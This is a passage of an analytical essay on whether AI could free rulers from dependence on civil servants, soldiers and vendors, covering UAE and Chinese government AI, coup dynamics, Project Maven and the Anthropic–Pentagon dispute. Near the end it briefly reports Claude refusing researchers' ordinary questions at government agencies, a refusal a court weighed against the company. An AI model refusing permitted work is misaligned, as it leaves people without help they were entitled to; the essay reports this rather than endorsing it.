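Much less is public about the police and security services. Officials in the city of Xiamen drew up a list of more than 100 possible uses of AI, according to the Georgetown research centre CSET. Most are harmless, such as finding errors in paperwork, but several would serve surveillance. These are proposals, so they are evidence of what local officials want rather than what they have.

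### The UAE's two-year target

In spring 2026 the UAE announced it would move half of its government sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* reports that the government would assess ministers partly on how quickly they did this. The prime minister said the agents would provide "autonomous execution and decision-making".

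Some services run by individual emirates already complete transactions, according to WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), which relays official figures from October. Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform renews certain licences and medical appointments without waiting for a request. In July, an AI agent renewed a trade licence in Ajman for the first time. Dubai's electricity and water utility says it made 16 of its 21 services "autonomous" in less than 90 days, though 13 of these rely on a single framework for matching payments. TAMM also "processes 95% of requests using AI", but this could mean that AI handles the whole request or only one step.

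The federal government has delivered less. Its first four agents help staff with purchasing, tax audits, customer service and technical support, according to The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026). In September it unveiled 32 AI assistants that analyse proposals and recommend decisions to ministers, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). The work of policy advisers may therefore change before that of many clerks. The cabinet approved the strategy and the shared platform for federal agents only in late November, about seven months into the two years. Mira, an assistant that will connect people to federal services, is due in March 2027. The American government has similar plans for America.gov, so it is not obviously far behind.

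The target may also have become easier to meet. In November the cabinet aimed to move half of government operations to models "supported by Agentic AI". Translation may explain some of the change, but an office where staff only consult an agent would meet the November target but not the one announced in spring.

Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister in charge, says agentic AI "does not replace people", according to Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*. He might say this to reassure staff even if it weren't true, but the government does plan to train 80,000 federal employees. The figures it has released count transactions, services and trainees, and don't measure whether ministries need fewer people. Gulf governments have also long used public jobs to share oil income with their citizens, so they could lose support by cutting many of those jobs, even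 without unions.

### Frictions peculiar to autocracies

Officials whose careers depend on good figures have a reason to invent them, and in an autocracy fewer outsiders can catch them doing it. In 2017 the governor of Liaoning admitted that the province had falsified its fiscal data for several years. A model trained on such records would treat the false figures as accurate.

AI can help a ruler find officials who falsify reports. Cowhig (2026), in *AI Enlisted in PRC Efforts at Anti-Corruption*, introduces a Chinese essay that argues for using AI against corrupt officials. For example, software could compare a county's reported harvest with satellite images, and nobody could bribe it in the ordinary way. But Cowhig notes that the results always depend on who controls the data and who sets the criteria for suspicious behaviour. If the county supplies both the harvest figures and the sales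 figures, it can make them agree.

A dictator must also weigh competence against loyalty when he chooses his subordinates. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a working paper from the University of Chicago, presents a model in which this problem reinforces itself. Repression reduces the immediate threat to the regime but gives the dictator more to lose if he falls. He then puts more weight on loyalty than on competence, which makes bad decisions more likely.

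An authoritarian ruler would not have to choose between competence and loyalty if he had a highly competent AI system that was loyal only to him, but he would have trouble confirming that a system met both conditions. The people who test it for him may be afraid to report faults. In the United States, METR and government auditors publish many of the failures they find, so a president can learn about them from the press. A ruler who forbids such publication hears about failures only from his own subordinates. He could have rival teams test each other's systems, as some dictators set rival security services to watch each other, but he would then need more trusted experts.

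Censorship can make AI models less useful. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared how DeepSeek and four Western models rated the acceptability of behaviour in various scenarios. DeepSeek's ratings differed most from the others when the prompts were in Mandarin and concerned institutions. According to the paper, this is consistent with political moderation of topics such as corruption, though the analysis was exploratory.

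Under China's guidelines, departments should filter sensitive content and decide which questions a model will refuse. The guidelines also suggest using models to judge from public feedback whether policies are working. If a housing policy fails because officials take bribes, a model that avoids the subject will probably get the cause wrong. The leadership could keep an unfiltered model for itself, but the staff who ran it would learn what the Party hides from everyone else.

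Authoritarian governments can also depend on chips from abroad. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, and Thome described shortages of computing power and energy as a bottleneck for local governments in 2025. These shortages hinder expansion more than they threaten existing services, because a city that already has the hardware and a downloaded model can keep using both. China is also rapidly expanding its own chip manufacturing, according to McBride's *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition* (2025). The UAE also relies on foreign companies. Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle and Amazon Web Services are among the nine partners that will train its staff, according to WAM's *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships* (2026).

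### Can AI mislead the ruler who relies on it?

In *Spirals of Delusion* (Foreign Affairs, 2022), Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue that AI may make autocrats' judgment worse. Autocrats lack the information that elections and open debate provide. Machine learning seems to offer a substitute because it can estimate from data whether people like what the government is doing. But the data may already contain the regime's biases, which the system then returns as findings. Democracies also use biased systems, but people who see that they are being harmed can protest and sometimes get the system changed. In an autocracy, the bias is more likely to stay hidden from those at the top. AI can therefore weaken such regimes by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*).

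Suppose 40% of a province opposes a new land policy and the other 60% supports it. Every supporter says so online, but only one opponent in ten dares to. For every 100 people, the software counts 60 supporters and four critics, so it reports about 6% opposition. If the police then arrest two of the critics, the next report shows about 3%, and the arrests look like a success. A more powerful model trained on the same posts would not fix this, because the other 36 opponents never posted their views.

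A ruler could reply that his human informants are no better. Officials who falsify harvests will probably falsify public opinion too, so software that is wrong in a predictable way might still improve on them. He could also use evidence that is harder to fake than an online comment, such as what people buy or whether they move away. China's guidelines suggest combining public feedback with market reactions and economic indicators. The essay appeared before ChatGPT, and today's models can draw on much more varied material. These arguments are reasonable as long as people don't know what the government is watching. Once they learn that it punishes them for moving away or closing a shop, they will start to hide those things too.

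Even if Farrell, Newman and Wallace are right, their argument is about how well an autocrat governs, not how many people he needs. A ruler who doesn't know his information is wrong has no reason to delay replacing his staff. Replacing them also cuts off the bad news they pass upward, so with obedient machines he could stay mistaken for longer and still remain in power.

### States in general or rule-bound democracies?

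Of the obstacles sceptics cite, courts, unions and legislatures mainly affect democracies, but errors, manipulation, old records and staff who comply only for show affect states in general. These general obstacles seem to account for much of the present delay in China and the UAE, which have fewer legal limits and have announced AI quickly but have not shown that it replaces officials. However, these are only two countries, and their announcements mostly concern permits, hotlines and office work.

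The general obstacles should shrink as software improves, but legal barriers will not. If so, the difference in friction between democracies and autocracies is small now and will grow once AI can do the work reliably. A democratic government would then still have to change the law before replacing its caseworkers or police, while an autocrat would mainly have to decide whether he trusted the machines more than the people they would replace.

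## How much of the state's staff must be replaced before a ruler stops depending on it?

Even a ruler who trusts AI may depend on the few people it hasn't replaced. Suppose an agency employs 10,000 people and AI takes over 99% of their work, leaving 100. Whether those 100 can still stop the ruler depends on whether the agency needs every task done. In a weakest-link model it does, so any one of the 100 can bring the agency to a halt. In a threshold model the ruler needs only some minimum share of the work, and if AI already does that much, all 100 can walk out without doing him much harm.

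### When every task is essential

The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, sets out the weakest-link idea. It multiplies the quality of each step in a process to get the value of the whole. A benefit payment might take four steps: checking who the claimant is, working out what she is owed, authorising the payment and releasing the money. If software does three of them perfectly and nobody authorises the payment, the result is 1 × 1 × 1 × 0, and the claimant gets nothing.

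Partial automation makes the remaining people more valuable. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes the economist David Autor's argument that when automation makes some steps cheaper, faster or more reliable, it raises the value of the remaining human steps. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that workers can concentrate on fewer things. An official who used to divide eight hours among eight tasks can spend the whole day on one if machines do the other seven, and she will probably do it better. Gans and Goldfarb find that pay can rise under partial automation for this reason, and that forecasts overstate job losses if they simply count how many of a job's tasks AI can do.

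Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a formula that shows how hard it is to make up for a scarce task:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ below 1

Here Yᵢ is how much of each task gets done, and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is one half, the formula reduces to Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …). If software can assess a million claims a day and officials can authorise 10,000, the agency completes about 9,900. Making the software ten times faster adds only about 90 claims a day, whereas doubling the number officials can authorise nearly doubles the total.

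Even if the 100 remaining officials do essential tasks, they have leverage only as long as the ruler can't replace them. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the tasks are essential, but another worker or a machine can take over from the person doing each one. The US Treasury's payment system is about as essential as anything in government, yet David Lebryk's refusal to open it to DOGE delayed the administration by only a few days.

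### When the ruler needs only enough

Many government tasks can be done independently of one another. If a third of tax inspectors stop work, the other two-thirds go on collecting. Let *m* be the smallest share of a function's normal output that a ruler can get by on, and *a* the share that AI produces without staff. If all the remaining employees refuse to work, output falls to *a*, so refusal fails once *a* reaches *m*.

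In the agency of 10,000, with m at 60% and everyone doing the same amount of work, a strike before any automation succeeds if more than 4,000 people join. Once AI does half the work, a strike still needs more than 4,000 people, but only 5,000 are left, so the share who must join rises from more than two in five to more than four in five. In general, a strike needs more than (1 − m)/(1 − a) of the remaining staff. This threshold reaches 100% when AI does 60% of the work, so the ruler stops depending on his staff at that point, long before 99%. Sharp's condition that refusal be widespread becomes harder to meet even earlier, because persuading four in five colleagues to risk their jobs is much harder than persuading two in five.

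Governments sometimes discover that m is lower than their staff believed. When President Reagan dismissed the striking air traffic controllers in 1981, supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who hadn't joined the strike took over, and most flights soon resumed on a reduced schedule. Air traffic control looks like a weakest-link function, since a plane needs someone to guide it at every stage. But the government could cut the number of flights, so the number of controllers it needed depended on how many flights the country could do without.

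The minimum also depends on how long a stoppage lasts and whom it hurts. A ruler can manage without tax auditors for months but without air defence for perhaps only an hour. He may tolerate a long stoppage in disability benefits, because the harm falls on claimants, but hardly any in soldiers' pay.

### What the last hundred can ask for

Replacing part of the staff also makes the loyalty of the rest cheaper to buy. A fund of $10 million would give 10,000 employees $1,000 each, and few would overlook a crime for that. Divided among 100 people, it would give them $100,000 each. If each post cost $80,000 a year, cutting the other 9,900 would save $792 million a year before the cost of the AI, and the fund would use little more than 1% of that. But if each of the 100 can stop the agency alone, each may hold out for much more than $100,000.

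Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), helps predict who would gain more from this bargain. In their account, a leader stays in power by satisfying a "winning coalition", the people whose support he needs. He draws it from a larger group of possible supporters, the "selectorate". A leader with a large coalition has to offer things that benefit everybody, such as roads or clinics, because private rewards would come to very little per person. A leader with a small coalition can pay its members directly. AI that reduces the number of people a ruler needs would therefore let him move money from clinics to bonuses.

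In the theory, supporters' loyalty also depends on whether a rival would keep them on. If 10,000 people could do the 100 jobs and the rival chose among them at random, an official who backed him would have a one in 100 chance of keeping her job, so she would have a lot to lose. If only the present 100 can do the jobs, any rival would need all of them, so the ruler has to offer them more than the rival does.

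Just after the automation, the remaining 100 would be fairly easy to replace, because 9,900 former colleagues would still know the work. As those people forgot it, or the systems changed, the 100 would become harder to replace, and their leverage might rise for some years until AI learned their tasks too. A careful ruler would train replacements in the meantime, because he could not count on all the people he had dismissed to come back.

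Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues developed their theory to explain how governments spend money and how long leaders last. Critics have questioned whether their statistical tests separate the effect of coalition size from that of democracy itself. The theory is more useful here for reasoning about the bargain between a ruler and the coalition than for predicting how much the ruler must give its members.

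### Would one of them leak?

One person can expose a plan that everyone else keeps secret. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each person who knows of an unlawful plan has an independent 1% chance of leaking it. The chance that none of n people leaks is then 0.99^n, which is 90% for 10 people, 37% for 100 and 0.004% for 1,000. A ruler who cut the number of people who know from 1,000 to 100 would still probably see his plan exposed. If the $100,000 from the loyalty fund reduced each person's chance of leaking to 0.1%, the chance of keeping the secret among 100 people would rise to 90%.

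Real people don't decide independently. An order that outrages one official may outrage her whole office, and a colleague's arrest can frighten everyone into silence at once. Suppose instead that nine out of ten plans are ones that nobody would leak, but the tenth is so shocking that each person has a 10% chance of leaking it. Each person's average chance of leaking a plan is still 1%, but the chance that nobody leaks is now 90% with a staff of 1,000 and 93% with a staff of ten. Cutting the staff hardly improves the ruler's overall chance of keeping a plan secret, but it matters a great deal for the shocking plan, which ten people would keep secret 35% of the time and 100 people almost never.

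The simple formula therefore exaggerates how much secrecy a ruler gains in ordinary times by shrinking his staff. He gains the most secrecy when he wants to do something nearly all his staff would find appalling.

### A few battalions

Seizing power takes far fewer people than running a country. According to Forethought, coups have succeeded with just a few battalions (units of several hundred soldiers each) where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Its notes give even smaller examples, taken from the political scientist Erica De Bruin. In 1967, 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Another example is weaker because French troops restored Gabon's president, Léon M'Ba, within days after about 150 soldiers overthrew him in February 1964 (Forethought gives the year as 1963).

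Ten soldiers can't defeat an army, so the claim holds only if the rest of the army lets them win. The number of people needed to seize a capital, m, is tiny if nobody resists and could be more than half the armed forces if everybody does. We therefore can't work out from a head count how many loyal machines a plotter would need.

The standard explanation of why other soldiers stand aside comes from the political scientist Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*, which draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. Singh treats a coup as a coordination problem. Each officer wants to end up on the winning side, so he backs whoever he expects the others to back. Most of the officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice, according to a review in War on the Rocks. Plotters therefore do best when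 they make success look inevitable, for example by announcing on the radio that they have already won. Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that Singh borrows this idea from the political scientist Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge. A broadcast works because every officer who hears it knows that the others have heard it too.

The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* objects that one of Singh's own cases counts against the book's argument. That coup collapsed when mid-level officers loyal to the government confronted and arrested the plotters, so loyalty seems to have mattered more than messaging. The objection matters for the sceptical case, which relies on people who will refuse an order even when they expect to lose. If most officers just follow the likely winner, a state has fewer such people than its number of soldiers suggests.

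In Madagascar in October 2025, a small part of the army was enough to bring down a president. Deadly protests over water and power cuts had lasted more than two weeks. On 11 October soldiers from CAPSAT, a unit responsible for personnel, administrative and technical services, called on the other security forces to refuse orders to fire on the crowds, and joined the protesters in the capital. Part of the gendarmerie also joined them. President Andry Rajoelina left the country, and by 14 October a CAPSAT colonel, Michael Randrianirina, had taken power. A CAPSAT mutiny had helped put Rajoelina in office in 2009, so other soldiers had reason to think its choice would decide the outcome again.

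This is a mixed example of human refusal as a safeguard, since it ended with a soldier in charge. It also shows that leverage doesn't always come from a person's job. The army could have managed for a while without its personnel files. CAPSAT mattered because its members were armed soldiers whom other soldiers would listen to. Yet AI might take over personnel administration early, and an army that automated it would have fewer people in such a unit, even though nobody would describe the change as automating the use of force.

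Loyal machines would also change what human soldiers expect of each other. A robot that always obeys its commander will fire when ordered to, regardless of who is winning. If such robots made up a third of the capital's garrison, officers in the other two-thirds could no longer hope that everybody would stand aside. Many of them might back the ruler for the same self-interested reasons that Singh's officers gave. Refusal could then fail even though the machines were too few to defeat the rest of the army. The effect would be weaker if officers doubted that the machines worked or suspected that a rival had hacked them.

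Holding a country after a coup takes more people than seizing it, as the officers in Davidson's Ghanaian example discovered. Political scientists have found that more mechanised armies tend to do worse against insurgents. One explanation is that soldiers who travel in vehicles learn less from local people.

### What 20 people did with Project Maven

Writers who think that AI can cut the number of people needed for military force often cite Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme that began in 2017. Rozenshtein describes it as a video analysis programme and says that 20 people using it now do work that once required 2,000.

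A military targeting cell finds possible targets, checks which are lawful, ranks them and assigns them to units that can fire. The cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq had more than 2,000 people. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises, matched that cell's performance with about 20. Probasco interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and attended one of the exercises.

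The ratio is for one staff process, and software that recognises objects in images is only part of the reason for it. The system also gave the corps easier access to satellite data and passed requests along digitally, where staff had previously done much of this by hand. Twenty years of ordinary progress in computing would probably have produced some of the saving anyway. The corps achieved the result in exercises that started with simulations and built up to live fire at practice targets. The 20 people don't include gun crews, pilots or the staff of the 21 or more companies that worked on the software. According to media reports cited by CSET, the system has since been important in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026. That is evidence that it works in a war, but not of how many people ran it.

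The saving is also a small share of the whole force. XVIII Airborne Corps has roughly 90,000 soldiers, so even if all 1,980 people had come from its own ranks, it would have saved about 2% of them. A general could not fight without the other 98%. But cutting targeting staff removes people who know what the army is about to attack and can object or leak. On the same illustrative 1% assumption, a scandalous target would have an 82% chance of staying secret among 20 people and almost no chance among 2,000.

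People still approve each strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. According to Probasco, Army leaders hope firing units will use the system to make 1,000 good targeting decisions in an hour. If 20 people shared that work equally, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. The approvers could still refuse a strike, but they would have little time to find a reason.

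Maven's success may not spread quickly. CSET studied two other military processes, supplying ammunition to artillery units and scheduling daily air missions, and concluded that similar software could bring improvements on the same scale. It found that the main obstacle was access to data, much of which sits in slides and spreadsheets that each unit keeps in its own way. Armies have the same institutional friction that slows benefits offices, but a few determined officers with senior backing have already got round it for targeting, the process closest to the use of force.

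### Which functions fit which model?

An agency can contain both thresholds and weak links. In Pieroni and Rossello Roig's model of a bureaucracy, the routine tier, whose workers AI can replace, behaves like a threshold function, while the experts are a weak link. The investigators in CMS's fraud programme are probably a weak link too.

Benefits, tax, routine policing and surveillance mostly look like threshold functions, because each consists of many similar cases and a ruler can let some of them wait. In weakest-link functions, such as releasing government payments, controlling a power grid or authorising a nuclear launch, one step holds up everything after it. These functions generally need few people, whom a ruler can pay well and watch closely, though he may struggle to replace them if their skills are rare. Using force against a crowd or a rival fits neither model neatly, because the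 number of people he needs depends on what each of them expects the others to do.

Automation can also happen in jumps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models jobs as sequences of steps in which each hand-off between a person and a machine adds work, so AI tends to take over neighbouring steps together. If a permit takes ten steps and AI can do all but the fifth, the office may keep people on several of the steps around it to avoid two hand-offs. Once AI can do the fifth reliably, the office can automate all of them at once. Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may adopt automation in bundles even when the machines improve smoothly. A function that looks barely automated one year could therefore be past its threshold the next.

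Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow down the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because damaging a single link can do great harm. His example is a criminal who uses AI to hack the financial system. A resentful official at an essential step could do similar damage to a ruler, who would therefore have reason to automate that post early, even if doing so saved only one salary.

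### If the last jobs take decades

Economic models give good support to the view that full substitution will be slow. Jones and Tonetti simulate an American economy in which weak links hold back growth. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In an extreme scenario, where the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until about 2060. Jones and Tonetti call these numbers preliminary. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) find that even in an economy that eventually automates everything, the share of tasks left to people shrinks ever more slowly, following a power law.

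Even if full substitution takes a century, a ruler may stop depending on staff within a few years. If people's share of the work after t years is 1/t, it falls to half after two years and 10% after ten, but reaches 1% only after 100. In a function where the ruler needs only 60% of normal output, AI can supply that much after two and a half years, and staff can no longer stop the ruler by refusing to work. These speeds are invented, and Farboodi and colleagues describe an economy in the very long run rather than a single government office, but any curve that falls quickly and then flattens will leave a similar gap between the end of dependence and full substitution.

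A sceptic therefore needs evidence that partial substitution is slow, especially in the army, the police and the security services. There is some evidence of this. Most documented government systems assist staff or take over parts of their jobs, so *a* is probably still close to zero in most state functions in late 2026. Evidence that the last few posts will be hard to automate adds little for threshold functions, because by the time only those posts remain, the staff will have lost the power to stop the ruler. It does matter for weakest-link functions, where the people who keep their leverage will be a small group of specialists, many of them engineers or employees of suppliers.

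## Do rulers who automate come to depend on vendors and technical staff instead?

A ruler who replaced his clerks and guards with AI would still need people to build, run and repair it. Some would be his own engineers, but many would work for vendors, the outside companies that supply and maintain a state's models, cloud services and equipment. These people could restrain him as his old staff did, but only if they could withhold something he needs that nobody else would supply.

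### What could each of them withhold?

The companies that host a state's systems could disrupt it fastest. If a benefits office runs its software in a rented data centre, the owner can close the account and stop payments the same day. Security companies can also bring systems down quickly, even by accident. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals within hours. A strike by security staff would usually take longer to do damage, because systems keep running until an intruder finds a flaw that nobody has fixed.

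Integrators, the companies that connect models to a state's records and equipment, have less immediate power. A finished claims system can run without them until parliament changes the benefit rates and nobody else knows how to update it. Repair crews fall in between. In early 2021 the American inspector general for Afghanistan reported that, without contractors, none of the Afghan air force's aircraft would stay fit for combat for more than a few months. Most of the contractors left that summer and the government fell in August, though it had many other weaknesses.

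Chip suppliers would have to wait longest for a cutoff to hurt a state, because it can use the chips it already owns for years. An embargo mainly prevents it from adding computing capacity.

A model developer's power depends on where the model runs. The developer can cut off access at once if the model runs on its own servers, but it can withhold only the next version if the state has a copy on computers the developer can't reach. The American military had such a copy when it fell out with one of its developers in 2026.

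### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon demanded a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible.

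Those two uses are also the ones that would most help a ruler do without soldiers and informers.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Or he might compel it to provide Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private companies to supply what national defence needs. The judge later noted that this second threat would have meant the company was essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

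Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, and two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Claude.

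How long agencies gave themselves to stop using Claude is a rough measure of how dependent on it they had become. Several civilian agencies cut off access within hours. Government lawyers later described this as "choosing amongst optional AI models", which may be fair for an office whose staff used Claude as a chatbot. The Pentagon allowed itself six months because contractors had built Claude into their products.

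OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The deal included a "safety layer" that Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. ChatGPT and Grok did not reach GenAI.mil until the end of August, so installing replacements there took far longer than finding companies willing to supply them.

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged his use of them in separate courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for public criticism and had not given the company a chance to respond first. She also held that Anthropic was not an "adversary" under the statute in her case, which concerns sabotage, and that the statute did not let Hegseth forbid defence contractors from doing unrelated business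 with the company.

In the other case, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The second statute covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a system, and the majority held that the person need not intend harm. Ordinary model training, safety guardrails and limits on use can therefore count as manipulation if they risk disrupting what the government wants to do, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The dissenting judge thought this statute required malicious intent too.

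Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The judge in California had looked at refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and noted that the agency was using the commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The two courts also disagreed about motive. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court attributed the ban to the failed contract talks and found no connection with Anthropic's public statements.

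The surviving ban is narrower than the one Hegseth announced. It applies to work on Pentagon contracts, so a defence company may still be able to use Claude in its unrelated business. The Pentagon had set a deadline of 30 September to end all Anthropic-related activities. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The case was still pending in late November.

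### Who won?

The government got what it asked for from other suppliers and kept its power to exclude Anthropic, which had refused. But Anthropic did not have to give way. Unlike most soldiers who refuse an order, it had other customers to fall back on. On 19 November it listed on the Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The California injunction also helped, since Anthropic had estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

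The refusal took away very little that the Pentagon already had, and the Pentagon lost Claude because it decided to remove it. In the California case, neither side disputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it, or see what users asked it to do, so Anthropic's limits on use existed only in the contract.

Even so, the government found Anthropic hard to give up. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, the official who had written the case for it emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. In April, after the judge had suspended the president's order, the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly starting to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. A supplier whose product is clearly better than its rivals' keeps some leverage even after a public break, though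 here that leverage did not change the Pentagon's terms.

### The GSA's draft clause

In March 2026 the GSA published a draft contract clause that would settle such disputes in advance for civilian agencies. Suppliers would give the government an irrevocable licence to use their AI for any lawful purpose, and their systems could not refuse requests because of the company's discretionary policies. Sellers would also be responsible for the developers whose models they resold, and the models would have to be American.

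A developer could still decline to sell under such a clause, but it could not sell with conditions like Anthropic's. Unlawful uses would remain off limits, though in practice the agency's own lawyers would decide what was lawful until somebody went to court. A model trained to refuse illegal orders could also put its supplier in breach by refusing an order the agency considered lawful.

### Starlink, Microsoft and Google

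Other suppliers have restricted governments more directly. In September 2022 Ukraine asked Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the Starlink satellite internet service, to turn on coverage near Crimea so that its naval drones could attack the Russian fleet. He refused and said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in an act of war. (His biographer first wrote that Musk had switched the coverage off, then corrected this because it had never been on there.) The refusal immediately stopped one operation, but Ukraine attacked the fleet at Sevastopol with naval drones the following month. Ukraine also kept using Starlink because it had no comparable alternative.

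In February 2026 SpaceX worked with Ukraine to block unregistered Starlink terminals, which cut off Russian units that had been using smuggled ones.

In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft ordered a review and in September disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. By then, according to the Guardian, the unit had already moved the data elsewhere and was planning to use Amazon's cloud. The restriction caused the unit some trouble but probably did not end the surveillance.

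In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that now helps choose targets, and about a dozen resigned. Google promised not to build AI for weapons and let its Maven contract expire in 2019. Other companies took over the work, and Maven kept growing. Google dropped the promise in February 2025, and that December its Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform.

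Of these restrictions, only Musk's stopped a military operation, and only for a time. Microsoft and Google were easier to replace, and the states concerned had time to replace them.

### Can a few companies do what thousands of staff did?

A soldier can refuse an order because he knows what it is, but a vendor may not know how a ruler is using its product. Anthropic could not see the military's requests, so it could only forbid whole categories of use beforehand and trust the Pentagon to comply. Microsoft did not inspect its customer's files and learned about the recordings from journalists, who relied on leaked documents and on people inside Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. If software had done those people's jobs, Microsoft might never have found out. A vendor's ability to check a ruler can therefore depend on the human staff that automation removes.

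Companies can monitor their own cloud services more closely, and some do, but governments are unlikely to allow this for secret work. The version of Claude that Anthropic built for national security users recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic could not read the scores.

A supplier's refusal is less likely to stop a ruler when more companies could do the same job. Suppose four developers could each supply a model, and each independently has a 50% chance of refusing to support some plan. All four refuse about 6% of the time (0.5^4), so the ruler nearly always finds a willing supplier. Now suppose he needs a chip maker, a cloud company, a developer and an integrator, and can't replace any of them. If each independently has a 10% chance of refusing, at least one refuses 34% of the time (1 − 0.9^4). Suppliers that are less likely to refuse can therefore be a stronger check if the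 ruler can't replace them.

When one supplier refuses, agreeing becomes more profitable for its competitors because its contract becomes available to them. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, but their companies still supplied the Pentagon.

A government can also put pressure on a company in ways that don't work on a large workforce. It can offer one chief executive billions, or threaten him with the loss of every public contract and perhaps with prosecution. Trump, for example, warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during the phase-out. To do the same to 10,000 officials, a government would have to find out which of them were resisting. Anthropic argues that the appeals ruling leaves American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to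 Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company that won't send staff into a war zone without protection could now also be a supply chain risk.

Some people would welcome vendors losing this power. Thayer (2026) makes one case against it in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be sure the system will work when they need it. There is also a democratic objection, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei or Musk.

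Officials who resist a president are also unelected, but Livermore, the law professor who defends friction, thinks democracies need them. Those officials come from many backgrounds and have sworn an oath to the constitution or have legal duties to the public, whereas a vendor's directors answer to its owners. Musk based his refusal over Crimea on his own view of how the war might escalate, and the people it affected could not appeal. A vendor's refusal could stop an atrocity or a legitimate defence, and citizens have little influence over which.

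### How a ruler could escape

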